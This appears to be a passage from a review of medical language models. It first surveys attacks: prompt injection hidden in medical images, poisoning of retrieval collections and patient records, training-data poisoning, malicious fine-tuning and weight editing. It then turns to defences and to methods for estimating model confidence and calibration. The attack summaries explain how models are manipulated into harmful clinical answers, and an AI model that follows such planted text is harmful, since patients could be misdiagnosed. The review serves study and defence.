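*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would follow hidden text instructing them to overlook a cancer. The models had to describe images from 18 patients, each showing a confirmed cancer that was easy to see. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, endoscopy pictures, skin photographs and tissue slides. Some of the hidden text was inside the image, in letters so small or faint that a person would probably not notice them.

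| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacks worked on every type of image. Faint text misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as often as large, clear text did, but it was less effective against the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of the cancers when the text was faint, fewer than it missed with no attack, which suggests that results from 18 patients are noisy.

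Even without an attack, these models missed between a sixth and two fifths of obvious cancers, so they were already too unreliable for hospital use. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but it can't show how often it would work on current models. In July 2026, a group that included two of the same researchers extended the work to surgical advice in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*.

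Many medical systems look up documents before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker could plant a false document in the collection that such a system searches. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* argues that most earlier experiments unrealistically assumed the attacker knew users' questions in advance. It proposes an attack in which the attacker needs only a rough idea of what the collection contains, which makes outsiders a more plausible threat.

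*MPIB* (2026) is a benchmark of 9,697 cases that covers instructions in both the conversation and retrieved documents. It scores the clinical harm in each answer separately from the attack's success. In Lee and colleagues' success rate, by contrast, recommending ginseng for high blood pressure counts as much as recommending thalidomide in pregnancy.

A patient's record is a particularly useful target when several copies of a model work on a case as a team. Earlier attacks on such teams corrupted one member or the discussion, so the other members still had clean information and could disagree. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) points out that text planted in the record reaches every member. MAI-DxO's Dr. Challenger, for example, would work from the same altered record as the other roles. An unsupported clinical judgment in the planted text can mislead the whole team, even if the text contains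 no instructions.

### Training data

Data poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. Much of a model's training text comes from the web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker does not need access to the developer's computers.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues used a language model to write false medical articles, put them into The Pile, a widely used training dataset, and trained models on the result. In one version, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate, and increased harmful content by 4.8%.

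The increase is modest, and the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that it appeared in response to adversarial prompts, so the increase does not show how often an ordinary patient would get a harmful answer. But the attack was very cheap. At the same price per article, enough articles to make up the same share of a 10-trillion-token dataset would cost about $500. Getting the articles into the dataset is probably harder, and Alber and colleagues skipped this step by editing the dataset themselves.

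The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. An exam such as MedQA covers the whole of medicine, so a model can answer nearly every question correctly and still give false information about one vaccine, especially if the falsehood appears only in free text and the exam is multiple-choice.

### Weights

Anyone who can change a model's weights has the most control over it. Hospitals and companies often build on a model fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) by someone else, who could have trained it to behave harmfully before sharing it.

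Yang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 1,000 patient notes, paired either with normal answers or with harmful answers they had generated using malicious instructions. GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of test patients after training on normal answers and 20.4% after training on harmful ones. A dangerous drug combination appeared in 0.5% of its answers after normal training and 60.2% after harmful training. For Llama-3.3 70B, those figures were 5.5% and 94.5%. Once trained on harmful answers, the models needed no hidden instructions to produce them.

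Benchmark scores again did little to reveal the attack. The GPT-4o version trained to suggest the harmful drug pair scored 80.2% on MedQA, compared with 80.8% for the normally trained version. The gap was larger on PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts, where they scored 61.2% and 67.7%. A hospital would struggle to notice even that gap, because it would have no normal version to compare with the harmful one.

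This attack needs far more bad data than the one on The Pile. Its effect grew with the share of harmful examples, and for some tasks it levelled off only when these examples made up about three quarters of the fine-tuning data. An outsider who adds a few false records to a hospital's training set would therefore achieve much less than someone who prepares the whole set.

An attacker can also edit a model's weights directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) describes planting false medical facts by changing only 1.1% of the weights. The errors spread to related answers, but the models did as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

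### Defences

Most of these studies also tested a defence:

| Defence | Study | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct the model to answer ethically | Clusmann and colleagues | Successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 64.8% to 27.8%, with no benefit for the other three models | A longer prompt |
| Have a second copy of the model check the answer | Clusmann and colleagues | No benefit for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core | A second model call |
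| Detect disguised requests and remind the model of the disguise | Chen and colleagues | Small gains for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, larger ones for more vulnerable models | An extra model with 7 billion parameters |
| Paraphrase the input, against malicious prompts | Yang and colleagues | Success rate fell by 33 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama-3.3 70B | An extra model call |
| Paraphrase the input, against malicious fine-tuning | Yang and colleagues | Success rate fell by 43 points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama-3.3 70B | An extra model call |
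| Shrink unusually large weights | Yang and colleagues | Success rate for unnecessary X-rays fell from 100% to 72%, with less effect on some other tasks | Requires access to the weights |
| Compare the output with a database of medical facts | Alber and colleagues | Caught 91.9% of harmful outputs | About one flag in five was false |

Several of these defences would probably do worse against an attacker who knew about them. When Yang and colleagues included paraphrased prompts in the malicious training, paraphrasing the input lowered the attack's success rate by only 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and not at all for Llama. Paraphrasing a patient's note could also change a dose or drop a symptom. The detector of disguised requests identified the type of disguise with 97.7% accuracy, but it was trained on the same kinds of disguise, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would identify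 new ones.

The benefit of the ethical instruction is also uncertain, because that experiment used only images that showed a cancer and so could not measure false alarms in healthy patients.

The database in the last row is a knowledge graph, which stores medical concepts and the known relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. The check looks for the model's medical claims in the graph and flags those it cannot find. NYU Langone, where some of the researchers work, reports that it runs in close to real time on consumer-grade hardware. However, it could raise many false alarms. If half of the test outputs were harmful, the results imply that the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 1 output in 100 were harmful, it would flag about 9 harmful outputs and more than 200 harmless ones in every 1,000. It could also flag a true discovery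 that nobody had yet added to the graph.

*The Model Knows Better* proposes checking the input instead, by comparing each clinical judgment in the patient's record with the findings and removing those the findings do not support. The defence keeps supported judgments because doctors' earlier conclusions help with the decision. However, it might remove a correct diagnosis from another hospital if the test results behind it never reached the record.

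Other precautions do not depend on the model. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers let users see every prompt and that hospitals take fine-tuned models only from sources they trust. Clusmann and colleagues want people to double-check critical decisions. Double-checking would work well against hidden text in a scan, because a radiologist looking at the image can still see the tumour. It would help less when a pregnant woman at home asks a chatbot about nausea and cannot tell that the study it cites does not exist.

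## Comparisons of methods for estimating confidence

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from stated percentages, token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, activity inside the network, or features of its written reasoning. These methods differ in the computation and model access they require, and studies disagree about which works best.

### What each method does

The easiest way to estimate a model's confidence in an answer, such as a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100, often in a second request that includes the question and its answer. This works with any model. But the model generates the number in the same way as any other text, so it may not match the probabilities the model used to generate the answer.

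A variant called P(True) asks the model whether the answer is correct, then uses the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

For a multiple-choice question, the confidence can be the probability of the chosen letter. This requires no extra computation, but the provider has to release token probabilities, and some do not. A free-text diagnosis is harder to score because it usually has several tokens. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, describe a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a low probability, but the later ones had high probabilities because few other words begin that way. Averaging across the tokens gave a fairly high confidence of 0.754.

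Multiplying the probabilities would avoid this problem. If the first token had a probability of 0.10 and the other four had 0.99 each, the average would be 0.81 but the product only 0.10. However, multiplication penalises long answers, since ten tokens at 0.90 each give 0.35. It also splits the probability of a diagnosis among its wordings, so a model that assigns most of its probability to one diagnosis might still give "pulmonary embolism" 50% and "PE" 40%. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists both the length bias and the confusion of wording with meaning as basic weaknesses of token probabilities.

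Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and use the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence estimate. This needs only the text of the replies, but generating ten replies takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers, but accounts for how the less common answers are spread.

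A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. As a transformer processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Researchers record a hidden state h for many questions, note whether each answer was right, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b:

confidence = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ turns any number into a probability. Probes need access to the model's internals, so in practice they usually require an open model, but they add almost no computing time.

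For models that reason at length, the reasoning text can also be used to estimate confidence. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, noticed that this text often contained "Wait" or self-directed questions when a problem was difficult. They fitted a regression that uses the number of tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning to predict whether the answer is right.

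| Method | Access needed | Answers generated per question | Needs cases with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 1, plus a short rating | No |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 1, plus a yes-or-no check | No |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | 1 | No |
| Agreement among samples | Text | Often 10 to 20 | No |
| Semantic entropy | Text, or token probabilities for a weighted version | Often 10 | No |
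| Probe | Hidden states | 1, or none if read before the answer | Yes |
| Reasoning features | Full reasoning text | 1 | Yes |

### Semantic entropy step by step

To compute semantic entropy for the man with chest pain, software first samples ten answers from the model and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model usually judges. "Pulmonary embolism" and "a blood clot in the lungs" go in one group. "Massive pulmonary embolism" implies "pulmonary embolism" but not the reverse, so applying this rule strictly would separate them.

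Suppose seven answers mean pulmonary embolism, two mean pneumonia, and one means pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If all three minority answers had been pneumonia, the entropy would have been only 0.61 nats, with the most common answer still at 70%. Some versions weight each answer by its token probability instead of counting all answers equally.

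Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero, whether they are right or wrong. If the man actually had a tear in his aorta and the model answered "pulmonary embolism" ten times, the method would report no uncertainty. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) explicitly limits its aim to detecting "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. In its medical example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. The method is not meant to detect errors that a model has learned from faulty training data.

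Such repeated errors were common in Huang and colleagues' trivia experiment and on mARC-QA.

Agreement among a model's answers can also hide uncertainty in the case itself. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model trained on far more text about flu may output "flu" every time. Its answers would agree even though nobody could diagnose the patient from a fever alone.

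Medical researchers have begun to test semantic entropy. *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann et al., 2025) compares it with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's wording is. The researchers say perplexity fails to capture inconsistencies in meaning. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) applies semantic entropy to questions about medical images.

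### Token probability against stated confidence

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) report the clearest result in favour of token probability, in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. In May and June 2024, they gave nine models 2,522 MedQA questions and required each reply to contain only a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. For every model, the letter's token probability separated right from wrong answers better than the stated confidence did.

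| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, which leaves about 277 errors. Suppose a doctor reviewed only the answers below the cut-off that best separated right from wrong. Based on the reported rates, the doctor would read 28% of the answers and find 87% of the errors using token probability, compared with reading 38% and finding 74% using stated confidence. Results on new questions would probably be somewhat worse, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same questions they used to measure these rates.

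Raw token probabilities would still be misleading if taken at face value. GPT-4o's best cut-off rounds to 100%, so an answer with a 99% probability could belong in the doubtful group. Token probability's advantage also shrank for small models on unfamiliar material. On questions from mainland China, its AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b.

This experiment suited token probability unusually well because the models answered with a single letter and wrote no reasoning. A model that has written three paragraphs ending in "so this must be a pulmonary embolism" will give the matching letter a probability near 100%, even if its earlier reasoning was uncertain. The study also had to leave out Claude and Gemini, which did not provide token probabilities at the time.

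### Differences between specialties and types of question

Testoni and Calixto let models write long answers before choosing an option, and token probabilities did much worse. Across ten open models and 1,810 questions from 11 specialties, semantic entropy from ten samples was the best method overall. They grouped the answers by chosen option, so their result does not show how well software can group free-text diagnoses by meaning. Similarly, in an earlier comparison they describe, agreement among samples beat both stated confidence and token probability on diagnosis and treatment questions, though that comparison covered only a few models, all now old.

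The most accurate models did not always give the most useful uncertainty estimates. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, answered about half of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly, but its semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers better than any other model's. The model was also among the worst calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (89% against 85%) but less well calibrated.

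One possible explanation is that a weak model often guesses, and its guesses vary between attempts, while a strong model's few remaining errors are mostly misconceptions that it repeats. Bentegeac and colleagues found the opposite pattern with token probability, which worked better in more accurate models. The two results are compatible if repeated sampling mainly detects guesses, but nobody has tested this directly.

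Questions about procedures and operations were especially difficult. The medical model OpenBioLLM-70B had the highest accuracy on them, at about 72%, but also the worst calibration and discrimination. A hospital that chose the model for this accuracy would get little warning when its answers to such questions were wrong.

For the two reasoning models in the study, a regression on three counts of reasoning features nearly matched semantic entropy while using one answer per question instead of ten. But Testoni and Calixto fitted the regression to 40% of the questions and tested it on the other 60%, while semantic entropy was not tuned. This gave the regression an advantage, especially in calibration. It might do worse in a clinic with longer cases, where long reasoning would partly reflect the length of the record.

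Testoni and Calixto also tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers. Researchers use questions with known answers to choose a cut-off score, then include every option that passes it. The cut-off should keep the right option in the set for 90% of questions. Testoni and Calixto based the scores on 20 sampled answers. DeepSeek-R1-70B's sets contained the right option 93.8% of the time and averaged only 1.18 options. Llama-3.1-70B's sets were smaller, averaging 1.08 options, but contained the right one only 85.5% of the time and fell short of 90% in every specialty. OpenBioLLM-70B's sets narrowly met the target overall, at 90.1%, but contained the right option for only 86.2% of infectious disease questions.

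### Why a token's probability is not a patient's risk

The studies above concern whether an answer is right, but a doctor deciding whether to order a test needs to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's confidence could provide this probability. They converted vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements from 660 hospital patients into text, then asked Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B about sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. Physicians had established from the charts which patients had each condition.

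One method used the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked "Does the patient have sepsis?" Another used a percentage the model stated as its confidence. Neither method distinguished patients with a disease from those without it, with an average AUROC of 0.50 for token probability and 0.51 for stated confidence. The token probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so they were almost the same for every patient, however ill.

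A confidence estimate can be well calibrated and still be useless. Mistral's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.18 for arrhythmia and 0.21 for heart failure. A constant estimate of 33% would have had roughly the same error, because 16% of patients had arrhythmia and 11% had heart failure. If heart failure had affected a third of the patients, the same constant estimate would have looked well calibrated.

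The probability a model assigns to "Yes" would match a patient's risk only if training had connected the two. The risk depends on the findings and on how common the disease is in that hospital, while the model's probability depends on what it has learned about text that follows such a question, including any bias toward one option letter.

A conventional classifier trained on the same measurements did better than either method. When Gao and colleagues trained this type of classifier on the models' hidden states instead, it did nearly as well on sepsis, so the hidden states contained useful information that was missing from the answers. But that information may have been just the blood pressure and laboratory values from the prompt, and the new classifier may have learned what those values mean. Both language models are old, so the results do not show how well current ones estimate risk, although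 the distinction between the two kinds of probability applies to any model.

### Probes and unfamiliar questions

Hidden states can also help predict whether an answer is right. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on 400 MedQA questions and tested them on 100 others. They paired each question with one right and one wrong answer, and the probe had to distinguish the two using the hidden state of a small open model. The average AUROC across four models was 0.775.

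The probes beat agreement among samples by 6 to 11 points, but Mishra and colleagues put agreement at a disadvantage by using only three samples. The agreement score could therefore take only four values, which produced many ties. P(True), which needs no training, did about as well as the probe on the two larger models. Probes are still faster, and they can even work before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on general trivia. These probes predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly, and they outperformed the models' stated confidence.

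For medical questions, it seems easier to estimate confidence after the model has answered. *HARISSA* (2026), a system for models that run on local devices, found that a model's hidden state predicts correctness better after the answer than before it. A separate classifier given only the text of MedQA questions had an AUROC of 0.53, so the wording of a question is almost no help in predicting whether a model can answer it.

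The probes were fairly robust to changes in style. Mishra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the questions in the style of a patient, a hurried clinician or a casual internet user. The average AUROC fell by about 0.10, and clinical shorthand caused the largest drop. Testing on medical specialties that were absent from training lowered the AUROC by only 0.03. On 84 real questions from patients, the probes had AUROCs of about 0.69 for the two larger models, but only 0.54 for the smallest.

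The AUROC fell much more on a different exam, dropping by 0.21 to between 0.52 and 0.60 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance questions. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of those questions in MedQA's style to test whether format caused the drop, but the result hardly changed (0.559 against 0.561). They suspect that wrong options are written differently in the two exams, so a probe may partly learn the features of MedQA's wrong options. A hospital's own errors would differ from both, which is a strong reason to train and test a probe on local cases.

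### Consultations that unfold

Patients reveal information gradually, and a useful confidence estimate should rise as evidence accumulates. Ren and colleagues tested 27 methods on 583 cases, showing Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 between 1% and 100% of each case. They removed the answer options, so the models had to write a diagnosis. They could not use 16 of the methods with GPT-4.1 because those methods need token probabilities or other internal data.

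No family of methods performed best on every dataset. Stated confidence best distinguished correct from incorrect diagnoses on two sets of doctor-patient dialogues, while agreement among samples did best on the MedQA cases. For Llama-3.1, the entropy of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 on MedQA but 0.50, no better than chance, on one set of dialogues. A hospital that chose this method because of its MedQA result would have been misled about how well it works on those dialogues.

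Ren and colleagues also report how closely average confidence followed accuracy as information increased. Stated confidence followed it closely, with correlations of at least 0.98 for GPT-4.1 on all three sets. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation was calculated from only six pairs of averages, one for each amount of information, and accuracy rose almost steadily with information. The number of words in the record would also have correlated closely with accuracy, without showing which patients the model had misdiagnosed.

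MedConf, the method the paper proposes, checks whether the record contains enough evidence for the diagnosis. Suppose a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. Software retrieves 15 medical passages about appendicitis, and the model lists the expected symptoms and their importance. It then marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said. The fever is supported but decisive symptoms are missing, so the model gives a confidence of 30.

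On one set of dialogues with Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. That average is easy to beat because it includes methods close to chance, but Ren and colleagues report that MedConf also beat the best existing methods. Its practical advantage is that a doctor can see which symptoms are missing and ask about them. However, it still relies on the model to retrieve the right description and to recognise symptoms described in a patient's own words.

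### Ultrasound cases and newer models

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin et al., 2026) tested more recent commercial models. Each model answered 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The study also combined how often a model chose an answer with its average stated confidence in that answer, producing a "Top Weighted Score". For example, if a model chooses option A in 12 of 20 replies with an average stated confidence of 80%, A scores 12 × 80 / 20 = 48. If it chooses B in the other eight with an average of 90%, B scores 36. The higher score, 48, becomes the confidence estimate.

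| Model | AUROC, first stated confidence | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, combined score | ECE, agreement | ECE, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The combined score had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, but most of the differences are too small to trust with 94 cases. The true AUROC of Gemini's agreement score, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.90. Han and colleagues devised the combined score after seeing these data and say it needs testing on other data. The combined score is better calibrated because it multiplies two numbers that are at most 100%, so it is never higher than either one, and almost any reduction in confidence improves the calibration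 of an overconfident model.

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but its first stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, while GPT-5's did so moderately well. A finding about stated confidence in one company's model may therefore not apply to another's.

Asking a reasoning model the same question repeatedly is slow and expensive. Han and colleagues found that about ten replies were enough to stabilise the results. GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to give one reply and about 16 minutes to give ten, though a few extremely slow replies inflated the second figure. Running the requests at the same time would cut the wait but not the cost. A 16-minute wait might be acceptable for a scan that a radiologist will read in the afternoon, but not when a patient may be having a stroke.

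### Locating doubt inside a summary

A single score for a discharge summary is of little use, because one wrong drug name may sit among 200 correct words. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, estimate the uncertainty of each token. They run a finished summary through a model twice, once with the hospital record and once without it, and compare the probability of each token:

support = ln P(token | record, earlier text) − ln P(token | earlier text)

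If the record raises the probability of "metoprolol" from 0.05 to 0.60, the word's support is ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. If the probability is 0.30 with or without the record, the support is 0, which suggests that the word fits the sentence but does not come from the record. A classifier combines this figure with hundreds of others, such as how much of the model's attention falls on the record.

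Xiao and colleagues tested the method on 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by a language model, in which medical experts had marked unsupported facts. Their best classifiers had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.94, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for semantic entropy. But semantic entropy was not designed to check existing text, so they adapted it by asking the model to explain each sentence ten times. A model can explain a false sentence consistently. The new method also learned from marked examples and ran over 15 times faster than sampling.

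Even a method with an AUROC of 0.94 would raise many false alarms, because only about 2% of the tokens in the model-written summaries were unsupported. Average precision, which reflects the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported, was only 0.29 for the model-written summaries and about 0.55 for the doctors' summaries. A clinician would have to check several supported words for each unsupported one in a model's summary, which may still be much faster than checking every line.

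### Recalibration and training

Platt scaling corrects a model's confidence by fitting a curve to cases with known answers:

corrected confidence = σ(a × original score + b)

It chooses a and b so that the corrected figures match the outcomes as closely as possible. Isotonic regression fits a flexible step function that never decreases, which needs more data.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil et al., 2026) tested these methods on questions about medical images. All eight models were overconfident, and larger versions were no better calibrated. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, was right 65% of the time but had an average confidence of 95%. Asking for confidence in different ways helped little. On open questions, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of the medium-sized models' stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042, while the best prompt change lowered it only to 0.356.

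Platt scaling did not change AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. To improve that order, Byun and colleagues added a measure of whether the answer depends on the image. Their method alters the image and checks how much the model's answers change. If the model reports fluid around a lung with equal certainty after the X-ray has become unreadable, it probably did not get that answer from the X-ray. Adding this measure raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open questions.

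Small samples make the effect of recalibration hard to judge. Mishra and colleagues lowered their probes' average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135 with Platt scaling and concluded that the probes were still poorly calibrated. But they measured ECE on only about 100 answers at a time, and chance alone can produce an ECE of about 0.10 in a sample of that size. The recalibrated probes may therefore have been much better calibrated than 0.135 suggests.

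Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, made four versions of each image question by combining the real image or a black one with the original wrong options or replacements. The model answered each version ten times. If it was right seven times, training moved its stated confidence towards 70%. If blacking out the image lowered accuracy by 40 points, training also pushed the confidence down by about 40 points. Other parts of the training pulled confidence towards 50% to discourage extreme values and kept the answers from changing too much.

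They trained MedGemma-4B on questions from OmniMedVQA and tested it on that set and two others:

| Test | Accuracy before training | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.628, 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.533, 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.486, 0.514 |

On average, ECE fell from 0.416 to 0.155 and AUROC rose from 0.549 to 0.693. Most of the gain in AUROC came from the dataset used for training. On MedXpertQA, the hardest test, the model became far less overconfident, but its confidence scores still did not separate right answers from wrong ones. It had learned to give lower confidence on hard questions in general, which is safer than 90% confidence but does not help a doctor decide which answers to check.

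The trade-off was reversed on OmniMedVQA. Another method, SteerConf, had an ECE of 0.050 there, much better than the trained model's 0.184, but an AUROC of 0.693. Senoglu and colleagues explain that methods like this keep nearly all their confidence values close to the average accuracy.

### Choosing a method for a task

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the form of the answer. Token probability did best when a model had to reply immediately with a letter, and did poorly when it wrote a long answer first. The number of samples also matters, since agreement between sampled answers looked like a weak method with three samples and a strong one with ten or more. Probes, reasoning features and trained confidence usually had the advantage of training on questions from the same source as the test. No study compared all the methods on the same cases, and none included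 the strongest models of late 2026.

Token probability is a sensible first choice for a task with a few fixed options, such as sorting referrals by department, if the provider releases it and the model answers without reasoning first. For a free-text diagnosis from a closed model, sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning is probably the best option when time allows, but it will not detect errors that the model repeats. Also asking the model to state its confidence takes little extra computation and may help.

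A hospital that runs an open model can use methods that need fewer resources. P(True) needs no training and did as well as a probe on the larger models that Mishra and colleagues tested, so a probe is worth the extra work only if it does better on the hospital's own cases. In a consultation, a list of symptoms missing from the patient's account seems more useful than a percentage, because it shows the doctor what to ask next. To estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a classifier trained on patient data is safer unless a language model has matched its performance on local patients.

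## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The only confidence estimate most doctors and patients can easily get from a chatbot is a number it states when asked. Audits compare these numbers with how often the answers are correct. On exam questions, the stated confidence of the best-calibrated models in recent audits comes within about six percentage points of their accuracy on average. On medical images the gap is usually much wider, and in several tests stated confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

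### Exam questions by model and specialty

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 MedMCQA questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model first explained and chose an answer. In a second request, they repeated that answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

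| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if every score had been 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

The last column is the error rate, because a model that always reports 100 is overconfident by that amount. Gemini 2.5's ECE was barely below its error rate, so it probably gave nearly every answer a score close to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECE was slightly more than half its error rate. The difference of 0.003 between Claude and GPT-5 isn't meaningful, since each model's ECE varied far more than that across specialties.

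Boie and colleagues suggest that larger models in the GPT-5 family assess themselves better, but GPT-5 may have a lower ECE than GPT-5-nano mainly because it makes fewer mistakes. GPT-5's ECE was only 29% lower than if it had always given a confidence score of 100, compared with 40% for GPT-5-nano (last column).

Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin questions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The models were also most accurate on skin and least accurate on preventive medicine, where they were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues mentioned ambiguous answer keys as a possible reason but did not test this. A faulty key makes a correct, confident answer count as a confident error, so five faulty keys among 100 questions could raise ECE by as much as 0.05.

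With only 100 questions per specialty, chance also affects the ranking. GPT-5's accuracy varied between specialties with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and chance alone would produce about 2.8 points. Accuracy probably does differ between specialties, but a hospital should not use this ranking to decide in which specialties to trust a model.

### A gap is not a rate of errors

ECE measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, not the rate of confident errors. Boie and colleagues are therefore mistaken in saying that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong. A model that reports 60% confidence and is right 50% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, but none of its answers is confident. The ECE is also 0.10 for an underconfident model that reports 80% and is right 90% of the time. If a model reports 90% and is right 90% of the time, its ECE is 0, yet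 one in ten of its answers is a confident error.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) counted confident errors, defined as wrong answers with a stated confidence of about 80% or more, on 500 MedMCQA questions. GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.119, but 18.0% of all its answers were confident errors. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.040 and a confident error rate of 3.4%.

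This count also shows progress more clearly than ECE does. GPT-5 got 17.2% of the questions wrong, so about one in five of its errors came with high confidence. For GPT-4o, the share was more than four in five. However, GPT-5's average confidence was only 81%, so many of its correct answers may also have fallen below the 80% threshold, and a doctor who checked every answer below it might have many to review.

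Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings that clinical details might be missing. GPT-5's average confidence fell only from 80.9% to 79.8% under the strongest warning, which they interpreted as a failure to register uncertainty. But the questions had not changed, and GPT-5's accuracy did not fall. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, so a large drop in confidence would have made its calibration worse.

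### Confidence in right and wrong answers

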